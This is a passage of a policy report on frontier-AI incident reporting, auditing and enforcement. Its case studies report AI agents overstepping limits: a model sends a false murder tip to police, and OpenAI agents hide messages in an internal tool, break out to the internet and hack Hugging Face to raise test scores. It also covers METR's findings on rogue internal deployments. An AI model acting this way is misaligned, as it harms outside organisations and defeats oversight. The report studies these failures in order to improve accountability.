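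The federal government added its own incident-reporting mandate in October. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the administration acted after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems. Congress has not passed a law on reporting incidents with frontier models, so the mandate rests on the administration's influence over the companies. That influence is considerable, as Anthropic experienced in June, but a future administration could drop the mandate without a vote in Congress.

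### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form for one case, though it had no information about it. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

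Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes an AFP report that the model's instructions had barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal details or submitting anything destructive. Whoever wrote that list was thinking about damage to websites and accounts. A model could easily treat a false message to the police as harmless because it damages no software.

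Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted the false tip. The police had not known about the tip but found it in the site's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The authorities called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

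Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after telling the police. The report covers four kinds of behaviour, including exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and bypassing a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effect and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It briefed the White House, notified each government agency involved and did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

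Would any of the three sets of rules have required a report? All their deadlines depend on when the company discovers an incident or decides that one has happened. For illustration, the last column of the table below assumes that Anthropic did both on 1 October and that the rules applied.

| Rules | Report required? | Main reason | Deadline if they had applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No | Nobody suffered serious harm | 16 October |
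| California's SB 53 | No | No death, injury or catastrophic risk | 16 October |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | The same, and the act was not yet in effect | 4 October |

There are other reasons to doubt that the rules would apply. California requires reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and encourages them for smaller ones. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models. The European rules mainly cover models on the EU market. Haiku 4.5 is on that market, but the incident happened during Anthropic's own work and affected an American police force.

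The answer could have been different if the spam filter had failed. If a model had sent a similar tip to the police in Lyon, naming a real person, and officers had arrested him, Anthropic might have had to report a breach of fundamental rights within 15 days of learning about the model's part in it. In California the same arrest would probably not have to be reported unless someone was hurt. The model would have behaved the same way in each case, but whether a regulator heard about it would have depended on luck and a filter on someone else's website.

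The deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so even a rule that covered the tip would not have shortened the weeks in which nobody at Anthropic knew about it. A company that rarely searches its records will rarely have anything to report. The three sets of rules also direct reports to a regulator, and none would generally have required Anthropic to tell the police department that received the false tip, which was the one body that could have acted on it at once. European data protection law handles this better because it normally requires a company that loses personal data to notify the regulator within 72 hours and, if the risk to people is high, to tell those people too.

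### A clause that would have covered it

A government could close these gaps in an agreement with a developer. The time limits here are starting points for negotiation:

1. The company searches the records of every model that had internet access within 14 days of its use.
2. If a model has entered someone else's system without permission, or sent false information to the police, a court, an emergency service or a hospital, the company tells that organisation and the AI institute within 24 hours of finding out.
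3. It sends the institute a full report within 30 days, giving the date of the event, the date of discovery and the cause.
4. Every three months it publishes the number of lesser incidents, sorted by type.

Under this clause, Anthropic would have searched the July records by 1 August and told the police by 2 August, 66 days earlier than it did. If the full report had to include both dates, the institute could also see whether a company is getting faster at finding its own mistakes.

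Companies would object to the number of reports. If one transcript in a million contained something like the Philadelphia tip, a search of 481 million transcripts would produce 481 notices from a single company, and an institute with a few dozen specialists could miss the serious ones. The fourth paragraph is meant to address this problem. The second is deliberately narrow, and the parties could narrow it further after a trial period.

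A harder problem is that companies can suffer for reporting honestly. Anthropic looked for these cases and published them, then faced a week of headlines about a fake murder tip. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. A rival that searched less and published nothing would have seemed safer than either. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s through a confidential reporting system run by NASA. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty for it, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. In an agreement, a government could likewise promise not to use a prompt first notice as grounds for a penalty, while remaining free to act on late reports and on harm the company could have prevented.

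After a serious incident, citizens will expect the company to face consequences, and it could try to use this protection to escape them by reporting quickly. The protection should therefore cover only near misses and minor harm.

AI institutes should accept the same reporting duties as companies. None of the three sets of rules required AISI to disclose that AI agents took unauthorised actions in its own cyber test, because their deadlines apply only to developers.

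### Sharing incident information across the G7

The French minister for AI and digital affairs hosted the online meeting of G7 digital ministers on 20 October, less than two weeks after the Philadelphia disclosure. According to 春夏冬, who worked from the Japanese government's provisional translation, the chair's statement describes two groups of risks from frontier models. One consists of cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The other is deliberate misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

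The statement calls for G7 members to coordinate and converge in how they identify and understand risks and incidents and share information about them. It sets no common form, deadline or definition of an incident, and developers would cooperate voluntarily. The ministers also discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release. They favoured doing the practical work through existing bodies and frameworks, such as the network of AI institutes, the international standards organisations, the OECD's working group on AI and the Hiroshima framework.

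Canada had seemed to want a new organisation. In September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his international counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Using existing bodies is quicker and avoids a quarrel over who would lead a new one. But none of the bodies the ministers listed was built to pass on an urgent warning overnight. The Hiroshima framework, for example, collects policy descriptions that may be a year old.

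The G7 already has four groups that might hear about an AI incident: one for digital ministries, one for cybersecurity agencies, one for finance ministries and central banks, and one under foreign ministries. If a model broke into a bank through a flaw in widely used software, all four would have a reason to act, and each might assume that another was doing so. A high-level group is one option for coordinating them, particularly when something serious develops quickly.

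If the ministers decide to create the group, each government should have a contact who can be reached at night, and all of them should use the same one-page form for a first notice. They should also agree that a government that receives a notice about a danger to another member will forward it to that member within 24 hours, leaving out trade secrets. Senior officials could then meet about the few incidents that need a joint decision.

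Existing law may slow the sharing of incident reports between countries. California lets its Office of Emergency Services pass these reports to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. A warning from a company in San Francisco would therefore have to go through Washington to reach Tokyo or Rome. Other governments can avoid some of this delay if their own agreements require developers to send them the same first notice, at the same time, as any authority at home. They would still depend on the United States for classified details and for warnings from companies with which they have no agreement. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January, so it will also have the most influence over whether the group ever meets.

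## Auditing whether promises are kept

Companies write their own risk reports and incident notices, so a government that relies on these documents needs a way to check them. External audits of frontier developers are still rare. Most of what the public knows about whether companies keep their promises comes from researchers who scored the companies using published documents.

### How companies have scored

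The White House created no system for monitoring the pledges it obtained in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later did some of this monitoring in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

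Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

Some of these scores are misleading. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but half of them passed automatically because they made no audio or image models. Meta earned the child protection point for working with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. For the security of model weights, the paper gives two different averages, 17% and 23%, because Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in a table, but both are low.

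One promise in the Seoul commitments of 2024 was easier to check. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. When the deadline passed, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept this promise. Four more companies later made the same commitment, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published frameworks in 2025.

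*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored those twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for such a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better without inventing new practices. The paper also found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

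The newest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, so small differences between grades mean little.

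The index's more important finding about promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. A company that rewrites a promise before it falls due never technically breaks it, so anyone who checks only the current version will miss the change.

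These studies measure companies' disclosures better than their conduct. In the study of the White House pledges, a score of zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work but published nothing about it. Companies have good reason to say little about how they protect model weights, because details would help a thief. A study can also score a company too highly if the company publishes an excellent framework but ignores it in the week before a launch. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice.

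The scores also cannot show whether a pledge changed what a company did. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, but they would have reported them anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge on what they did about each part of it. This would make scoring fairer, but someone would still have to check that the reports were true.

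### How an audit works

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for auditing frontier developers. Many of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, but much of their advice comes from finance and other industries where audits are routine.

Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for hacking ability before any employee uses it for ordinary work. The auditor and the company first agree on a dated copy of the promise and on what counts as a new model, a test and ordinary work. If the company changes the promise during the year, the auditor should report the change and check each period against the version in force at the time.

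They must also decide what the audit will assess. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes between a compliance review, which examines whether a company follows its framework, and an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework is good enough. A compliance review could find that the company ran every test on time, even if an adequacy review would find the tests far too easy. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have committed to commissioning compliance reviews. A government should want both, and its AI institute may be better placed than a private auditor to judge the tests.

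The next step is to choose an auditor with the right skills and no stake in the result. The auditor needs access to staff, records and systems. To check the promise about hacking tests, the auditor needs the test logs, a full list of the company's models, records of when employees first used each one, and interviews with the engineers who ran the tests. The contract should also cover refusals to provide access. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor assume the worst about anything a company withholds without a good reason, as financial auditors already may.

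The auditor then draws a sample of models and compares the date of each test with the date the model was first used. It reruns some tests to see whether the results are similar, and checks that the model the company tested is the one its employees are using. The main danger at this stage is that the auditor examines whatever is easiest to see, such as a public chatbot, and misses riskier internal models. A company can also change a filter or give a model a new tool after the test, which makes the result out of date even though the model itself hasn't changed.

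The report should state what the auditor examined, what it could not see, what it concluded and why. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor should record any objections so that readers can judge them. Brundage and colleagues would give the public a summary and send regulators the full report only in some cases.

Once the company has fixed the faults, the auditor checks again. It should use a fresh sample, because a company can correct the files named in a report without changing the habits that produced them. Some findings also go out of date quickly. A yearly review may be enough for how a board makes decisions, but a new release or a serious incident should lead to another review, and software can track daily changes in settings.

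### Levels of assurance

A three-week audit and a three-year audit can both find no breach, but the longer one is much stronger evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor examines | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models |
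| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems, decision records, past incidents, staff from many departments | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any model, record or employee, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, computer hardware and buildings, with surprise inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

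Reading a company's documents falls below the first level because the auditor tests nothing. At the first level, the auditor still takes most of the company's statements on trust. At the second, the auditor gathers its own evidence and can catch a company that is careless or shows only its best results, but it assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. Only the top two levels are designed to deal with a company that lies.

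Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and, soon, the second for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, but thought that if serious investment began soon, the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth late that year. The fourth level matters most for agreements between rivals. They suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify shared safety standards, since neither would accept the other's word.

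The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even if they are several times too low, money is not the main obstacle. Second-level audits of all six companies that signed the White House accord would cost upwards of $6 million in total, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The accord does not specify an audit level, so a company that hires its auditor by 31 December could order a first-level audit of a single product.

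### METR's reviews of frontier developers

METR has come closest to auditing several frontier developers at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' full written reasoning, and the companies told it how they used and monitored AI in their own work.

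METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly resistant to the companies' security and monitoring. It expected agents to become much better at this within months. The pilot did not check particular promises, but it covered the companies' internal use of AI, which outsiders normally cannot see.

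The companies had no right to approve the public report, although METR had accepted that condition for some earlier work. They could still limit what the public learned. Any company could leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR disclosed these changes only when it thought the missing details were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor important enough to include, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

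METR disclosed all this itself and stands by its conclusions. Still, readers of the report cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. A government that wants to hold companies to their promises should require any withdrawal to be disclosed.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was too small and crude to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

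METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It published one review of the original text and another of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can see both what was wrong and how Anthropic planned to fix it.

For this work, METR could use material from its earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines its developer's work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. In the first review of this kind, METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's cuts to a similar report were justified on balance. Letting an outsider read the cut passages is a good compromise, because the public learns whether the company had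 a fair reason to cut them.

However, companies decide whether these reviews happen. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, may ask for an outside review of its risk reports. The trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. An agreement could make such a review automatic.

### Random samples

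An auditor cannot read every decision that a large company makes, but a random sample can reveal a lot. Suppose that 5% of a company's decisions to give staff access to a restricted model break its own rules. The chance that any one decision is clean is 0.95, so the chance that a random sample of 20 contains at least one breach is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The auditor would miss the problem about one time in three. To have a 95% chance of finding a breach, it needs a sample of *n* decisions, where

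0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

It must therefore check 59 decisions. If the auditor recognises only four breaches in five when it sees them, the number rises to 74.

These figures assume the company made many decisions. If it made only 100, of which 5 broke the rules, a sample of 45 would be enough. If it released a dozen models in a year, the auditor should check all twelve.

A sample with no breaches only sets an upper limit on the true breach rate. If an auditor checks 59 randomly chosen decisions and finds no breaches, that limit is about 5% at 95% confidence, so a company that made 4,000 such decisions could still have almost 200 breaches. That might be tolerable if the breaches involve late paperwork, but not if they involve unauthorized access to a model that can help someone make a pathogen. For serious rules, the auditor should also check cases that look risky,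 such as approvals on the night before a launch, and report them separately from the random sample.

This arithmetic fails if the company picks the sample. Of those 4,000 decisions, 200 broke the rules and 3,800 did not. A company that wants to hide the breaches can hand over up to 3,800 clean files, and the auditor will have no chance of finding a breach, though a bigger sample will make the false result look more convincing.

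The company can hide every breach without choosing the whole sample. If the contract lets it exclude 10% of its files as too sensitive, it can remove 400 files, twice as many as it needs to. An auditor should therefore refuse a general right of exclusion. If some files are too secret to copy, the auditor can send one person with security clearance to read them on the company's premises.

A company can also leave bad decisions off the list from which the auditor draws its random sample, so the auditor needs to compare the list with records the company keeps for other purposes. For example, if the list shows 30 trained models but the computing records show 34 large training runs, the auditor should ask about the other four. Some may have an innocent explanation, such as a crash.

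### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient. Barring fees that depend on the audit's result helps, but the auditor may still fear losing next year's contract. According to Brundage and colleagues, competition for such contracts led to rubber-stamping in finance before the 2008 financial crisis.

Other industries often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Such a limit is hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few clients. A specialist firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each, which exceeds both limits. To meet either limit, it would need other customers or funding from someone other than the companies it audits.

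Insurers could pay for audits, since they lose money when an auditor overlooks a risk. Or all frontier developers could pay into a fund that a public body uses to appoint an auditor for each of them. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these models, because there is little evidence on how well they work. For a G7+ agreement, the fund looks more practical, because the companies are few and known, and insurers may not want to cover catastrophic risks. But the body that appoints the auditors needs some independence from ministers, who might want a lenient report on a company they favour or a harsh one on a company they dislike.

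Auditors can depend on companies for access as well as fees. METR says that companies have provided access to models and tokens for its work. A research group without access cannot do its job, and METR admits that its need for good relations with companies affected the design of the pilot, including the option to leave silently. An agreement can reduce this pressure by guaranteeing access for a fixed period, whatever the auditor finds.

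Many AI experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Excluding them all would leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require everyone else on the team to declare theirs. They also want a waiting period before people move between a developer and its auditor.

Someone then has to check the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who would do this under the White House accord. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors, but the question is fair. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. It would set standards, repeat some audits to see whether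 it reached the same result, and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Several governments could appoint its board members so that no single country controlled it, and the G7 would be a natural group to start with.

### The shortage of auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profit groups and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by AI models, had about 15 to 20. Many of these people test models and have never examined a company's decision-making.

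Large accounting and security firms have plenty of people who can examine records and interview staff, but few who can judge whether a test for biological risk is any good. The quickest solution is probably for one lead auditor to hire specialists for particular parts of the audit, and to sign the report and take responsibility for it. Universities could supply more specialists, since many researchers and doctoral students have the technical skills and would welcome the income.

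Accreditation would help buyers recognise a competent auditor, but a strict scheme introduced too early would shrink the supply further. Governments could begin with a basic qualification and add specialist ones later. They should also stagger the start dates of companies' first audits, over a year for example, so that one good team could work for several companies in turn.

Auditors also need some legal protection. Most are much smaller than the companies they examine, and one lawsuit over a damaging report could ruin them. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow agreed practices. This protection should not cover carelessness, or nobody would be responsible when an audit misses something obvious.

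### Protecting secrets

Companies have good reasons to worry about what auditors might reveal. Model weights, training methods and security plans are very valuable to rivals and foreign intelligence services, and an auditor that works for several developers could pass one company's ideas to another.

A company considering buying a competitor may send a "clean team", whose members can read the competitor's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give an unfair advantage. An AI auditor could similarly protect a developer's secrets by working on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops, and by dividing the job so that few people see everything. As in government testing, the developer should not see the auditor's tests.

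Better technology may eventually let an auditor run tests on a model without seeing the weights and without the company seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system from the non-profit OpenMined, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

Governments outside the United States face another obstacle: American export controls may restrict what a developer can show to foreign nationals. A French auditor with a signed contract could still be barred from reading a company's files. A government that wants its own auditors to work with American companies should settle this with the US government before agreeing to a date for the first report.

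### Evidence from employees

Employees may know about things that are not on any list, such as an unrecorded training run or a test that a manager asked someone to repeat until the model passed. Auditors cannot find these by sampling, so whistleblowers are an especially valuable source of evidence of deliberate concealment.

Many employees have little reason to feel safe speaking up. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. The institute found no clear channel for whistleblowers at the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to manage such risks, so an engineer in another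 department who finds the same problem has weaker protection.

The governments that signed the Paris Call promised to set up confidential channels, and an agreement with a company can add to these. The company could promise that no contract prevents current or former staff from speaking to the auditor or the AI institute, and could give every employee the auditor's direct contact details. It could also bar managers from asking who has contacted the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the highest level of assurance include paying rewards to people who reveal hidden computing or theft. Rewards could attract false claims, but people who would risk well-paid careers may need a financial reward to come forward.

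An auditor should investigate a tip before relying on it, because the employee may have seen only part of what happened or may hold a grudge. The auditor can usually check a specific claim against logs, and should request those logs along with other records so that the company can't work out who spoke.

### Which promises an auditor can check

| Promise | Best evidence | How well an auditor can check it |
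|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The document and its date | Very well, and so can anyone else |
| Test each model before release | Test logs and an outside tester's copy of the results | Well, though judging the quality of the tests requires experts |
| Let a safety team stop a launch | Minutes, interviews and examples of launches it delayed | Partly, because the team may never have had to use its power |
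| Protect model weights from theft | Attempts by hired hackers to steal them | Partly, because a failed attempt does not rule out an earlier theft |
| Refrain from using a dangerous model internally | Computing records, access logs and whistleblowers | Poorly |

The easiest promises to audit are promises to do something, such as publish a document or complete a test, because keeping them leaves evidence that the company wants the auditor to find. Keeping a promise not to use a model leaves no such evidence, so the auditor has to know about every copy of the model and every computer that could run it. This is possible only at the top two levels of assurance.

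Promises about internal use are therefore the hardest to verify, although they may matter most. One example is Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to help with research on future models. An auditor could compare the date training ended with the date of the first research task in the logs. But the company decides when training has "ended", and an unfinished version of the model might already be helping researchers under another name.

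Such a promise is easier to check if the agreement also requires the company to keep records. The company would log every internal use of its most capable models, including unfinished versions, and send a sealed copy of the log to an outside body each day. The auditor could later open the copies and compare them with the computing records. A dishonest company could still run a model on machines it had left out of the log, but everyone who worked on those machines would have to keep quiet.

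## Acting when an agreement is broken

Suppose one of those employees talks, and the auditor confirms that the company has been running a model it promised not to use. Most agreements contain no penalty, so the government has to look for one in other laws. The table lists the possible responses from mildest to strongest.

| Response | Legal basis | Who can use it | Used against a frontier developer? |
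|---|---|---|---|
| Private request | None | Anyone | Yes, by the European Commission among others |
| Public naming | None, if the facts are true and no secrecy term covers them | Governments, auditors, campaign groups | Yes, against OpenAI in 2026 |
| Loss of early access or contracts | Contract terms or purchasing law | The customer, or whoever grants the access | Yes, against Anthropic in 2026, in a dispute over terms |
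| Action against misleading statements | Consumer protection law | Consumer authorities and, in the US, state attorneys general | Yes, by Florida and California against OpenAI |
| Private lawsuit | A law that gives the claimant a right to sue | People and organisations that suffered harm | Yes, against OpenAI and four others |
| Fine | A statute | A regulator or a court | Not yet under the EU's AI Act |
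| Limit on a model's sale | A product or export law | The European Commission, the US Commerce Department | Yes, by the US in June 2026, though not over a broken promise |

A private request is usually enough when a report is late or a document is missing, and it lets the company correct the mistake without publicity. Naming the company in public adds pressure from customers and recruits. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, 15 American states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But neither step can force a company to hand over a record.

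### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to force developers of general-purpose models to hand over records and other information, evaluate the models itself, order changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine companies, including for misleading answers to its questions.

The first test of these powers involves OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that their models broke out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's requests to leading developers cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of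 their models.

In October the Commission had only asked questions, although some headlines already described this as an investigation. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

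The companies' best defence is that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests of a research model, so some lawyers think the act doesn't cover the incident. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The act partly supports this view, because it requires developers of the riskiest models to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its sale.

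The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, which does not describe an escape well. OpenAI probably has the better argument for a model it never sold. The Commission's position would be stronger if the model was an early version of a product that later went on sale in Europe, or if a company was testing a model already on the market.

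The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. At least one of OpenAI's incidents seems to have, since California's lawsuit against the company lists the German website DseWiki among the targets.

### Whether a fine would deter

The AI Act caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of

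€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million,

so the percentage sets the cap for any company larger than that. With a turnover of €40 billion, the cap is

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion,

or about 11 days of sales. California's SB 53 has a maximum of $1 million per violation, which such a company takes in within a quarter of an hour.

A company tempted to skip a month of testing would compare the fine with the profit from releasing early. If *G* is that profit, *F* the fine and *p* the chance of having to pay it, the fine deters a company that cares only about money when

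*p* × *F* > *G*.

In the table, we assume that half of any extra sales is profit. The sales figures are invented, because nobody has published a good estimate of what an early release is worth.

| Effect of the early release | Extra profit | Chance of a €1.2 billion fine needed to deter | Chance of a €300 million fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales 10% higher for one month | €167 million | 14% | 56% |
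| Sales 5% higher for one year | €1 billion | 83% | Even certainty is not enough |
| Sales 10% higher for one year | €2 billion | Even certainty is not enough | Even certainty is not enough |

The cap is therefore high enough if an early release brings only a brief advantage, but too low if it wins customers who stay. Regulators also seldom impose the maximum for a first offence. The act bases the cap on the previous financial year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If the company's turnover had tripled to €40 billion in a year, the cap would be only €400 million.

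Restricting sales could cost the company more. If a fifth of its turnover comes from the EU, a three-month withdrawal would cost it €2 billion in sales, and the loss would grow until the company fixed the problem. But a withdrawal would also cut off European hospitals and firms that use the model, so the Commission will hesitate to order one except in an emergency.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

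On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to CNBC, it appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out LASST's account, much of which draws on reports by OpenAI and METR. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability without the classifiers that normally block dangerous activity. The agents turned an internal software tool into a hidden message board and, by 26 May, had used a flaw in the tool to reach the internet. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. On 10 and 11 July, the agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset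 to break into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, apparently looking for data that would raise their test scores.

LASST relies on a Californian law against accessing a computer "knowingly and without permission". OpenAI might answer that its agents did the hacking and that nobody at the company knew. A state law in force since January 2026 prevents developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. But it leaves other defences open, and LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. A claim of ignorance would be much weaker if OpenAI's staff already understood how the agents had misused the tool by the time of the restart on 7 July.

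LASST also has to show that it was itself injured. It argues that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public, which seems a weak basis for a case about another organization's servers. Hugging Face would be the natural claimant but has not sued. LASST is seeking an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without permission, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

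California's own case avoids the problem of injury, because its attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue on behalf of the public. He filed it on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about its safeguards. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. Yet it told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and by its own account it learned of the July attack days later, from Hugging Face.

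Bonta wants a court order, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, but $25 billion if each of 10 million misled users does. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory faces. Anthropic's disclosures support the claim that the problem is widespread, but a widespread failing can still be unlawful.

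Four other non-profits went further on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites the false tip to the Philadelphia police among other incidents. They want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A judge could more easily order one company to stay out of other people's computers than order five to stop their research.

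Governments outside the United States can also sue in U.S. courts. British Columbia has sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco, alleging that the company could have prevented a school shooting by warning the police about the attacker's use of ChatGPT.

### How a voluntary promise gains legal force

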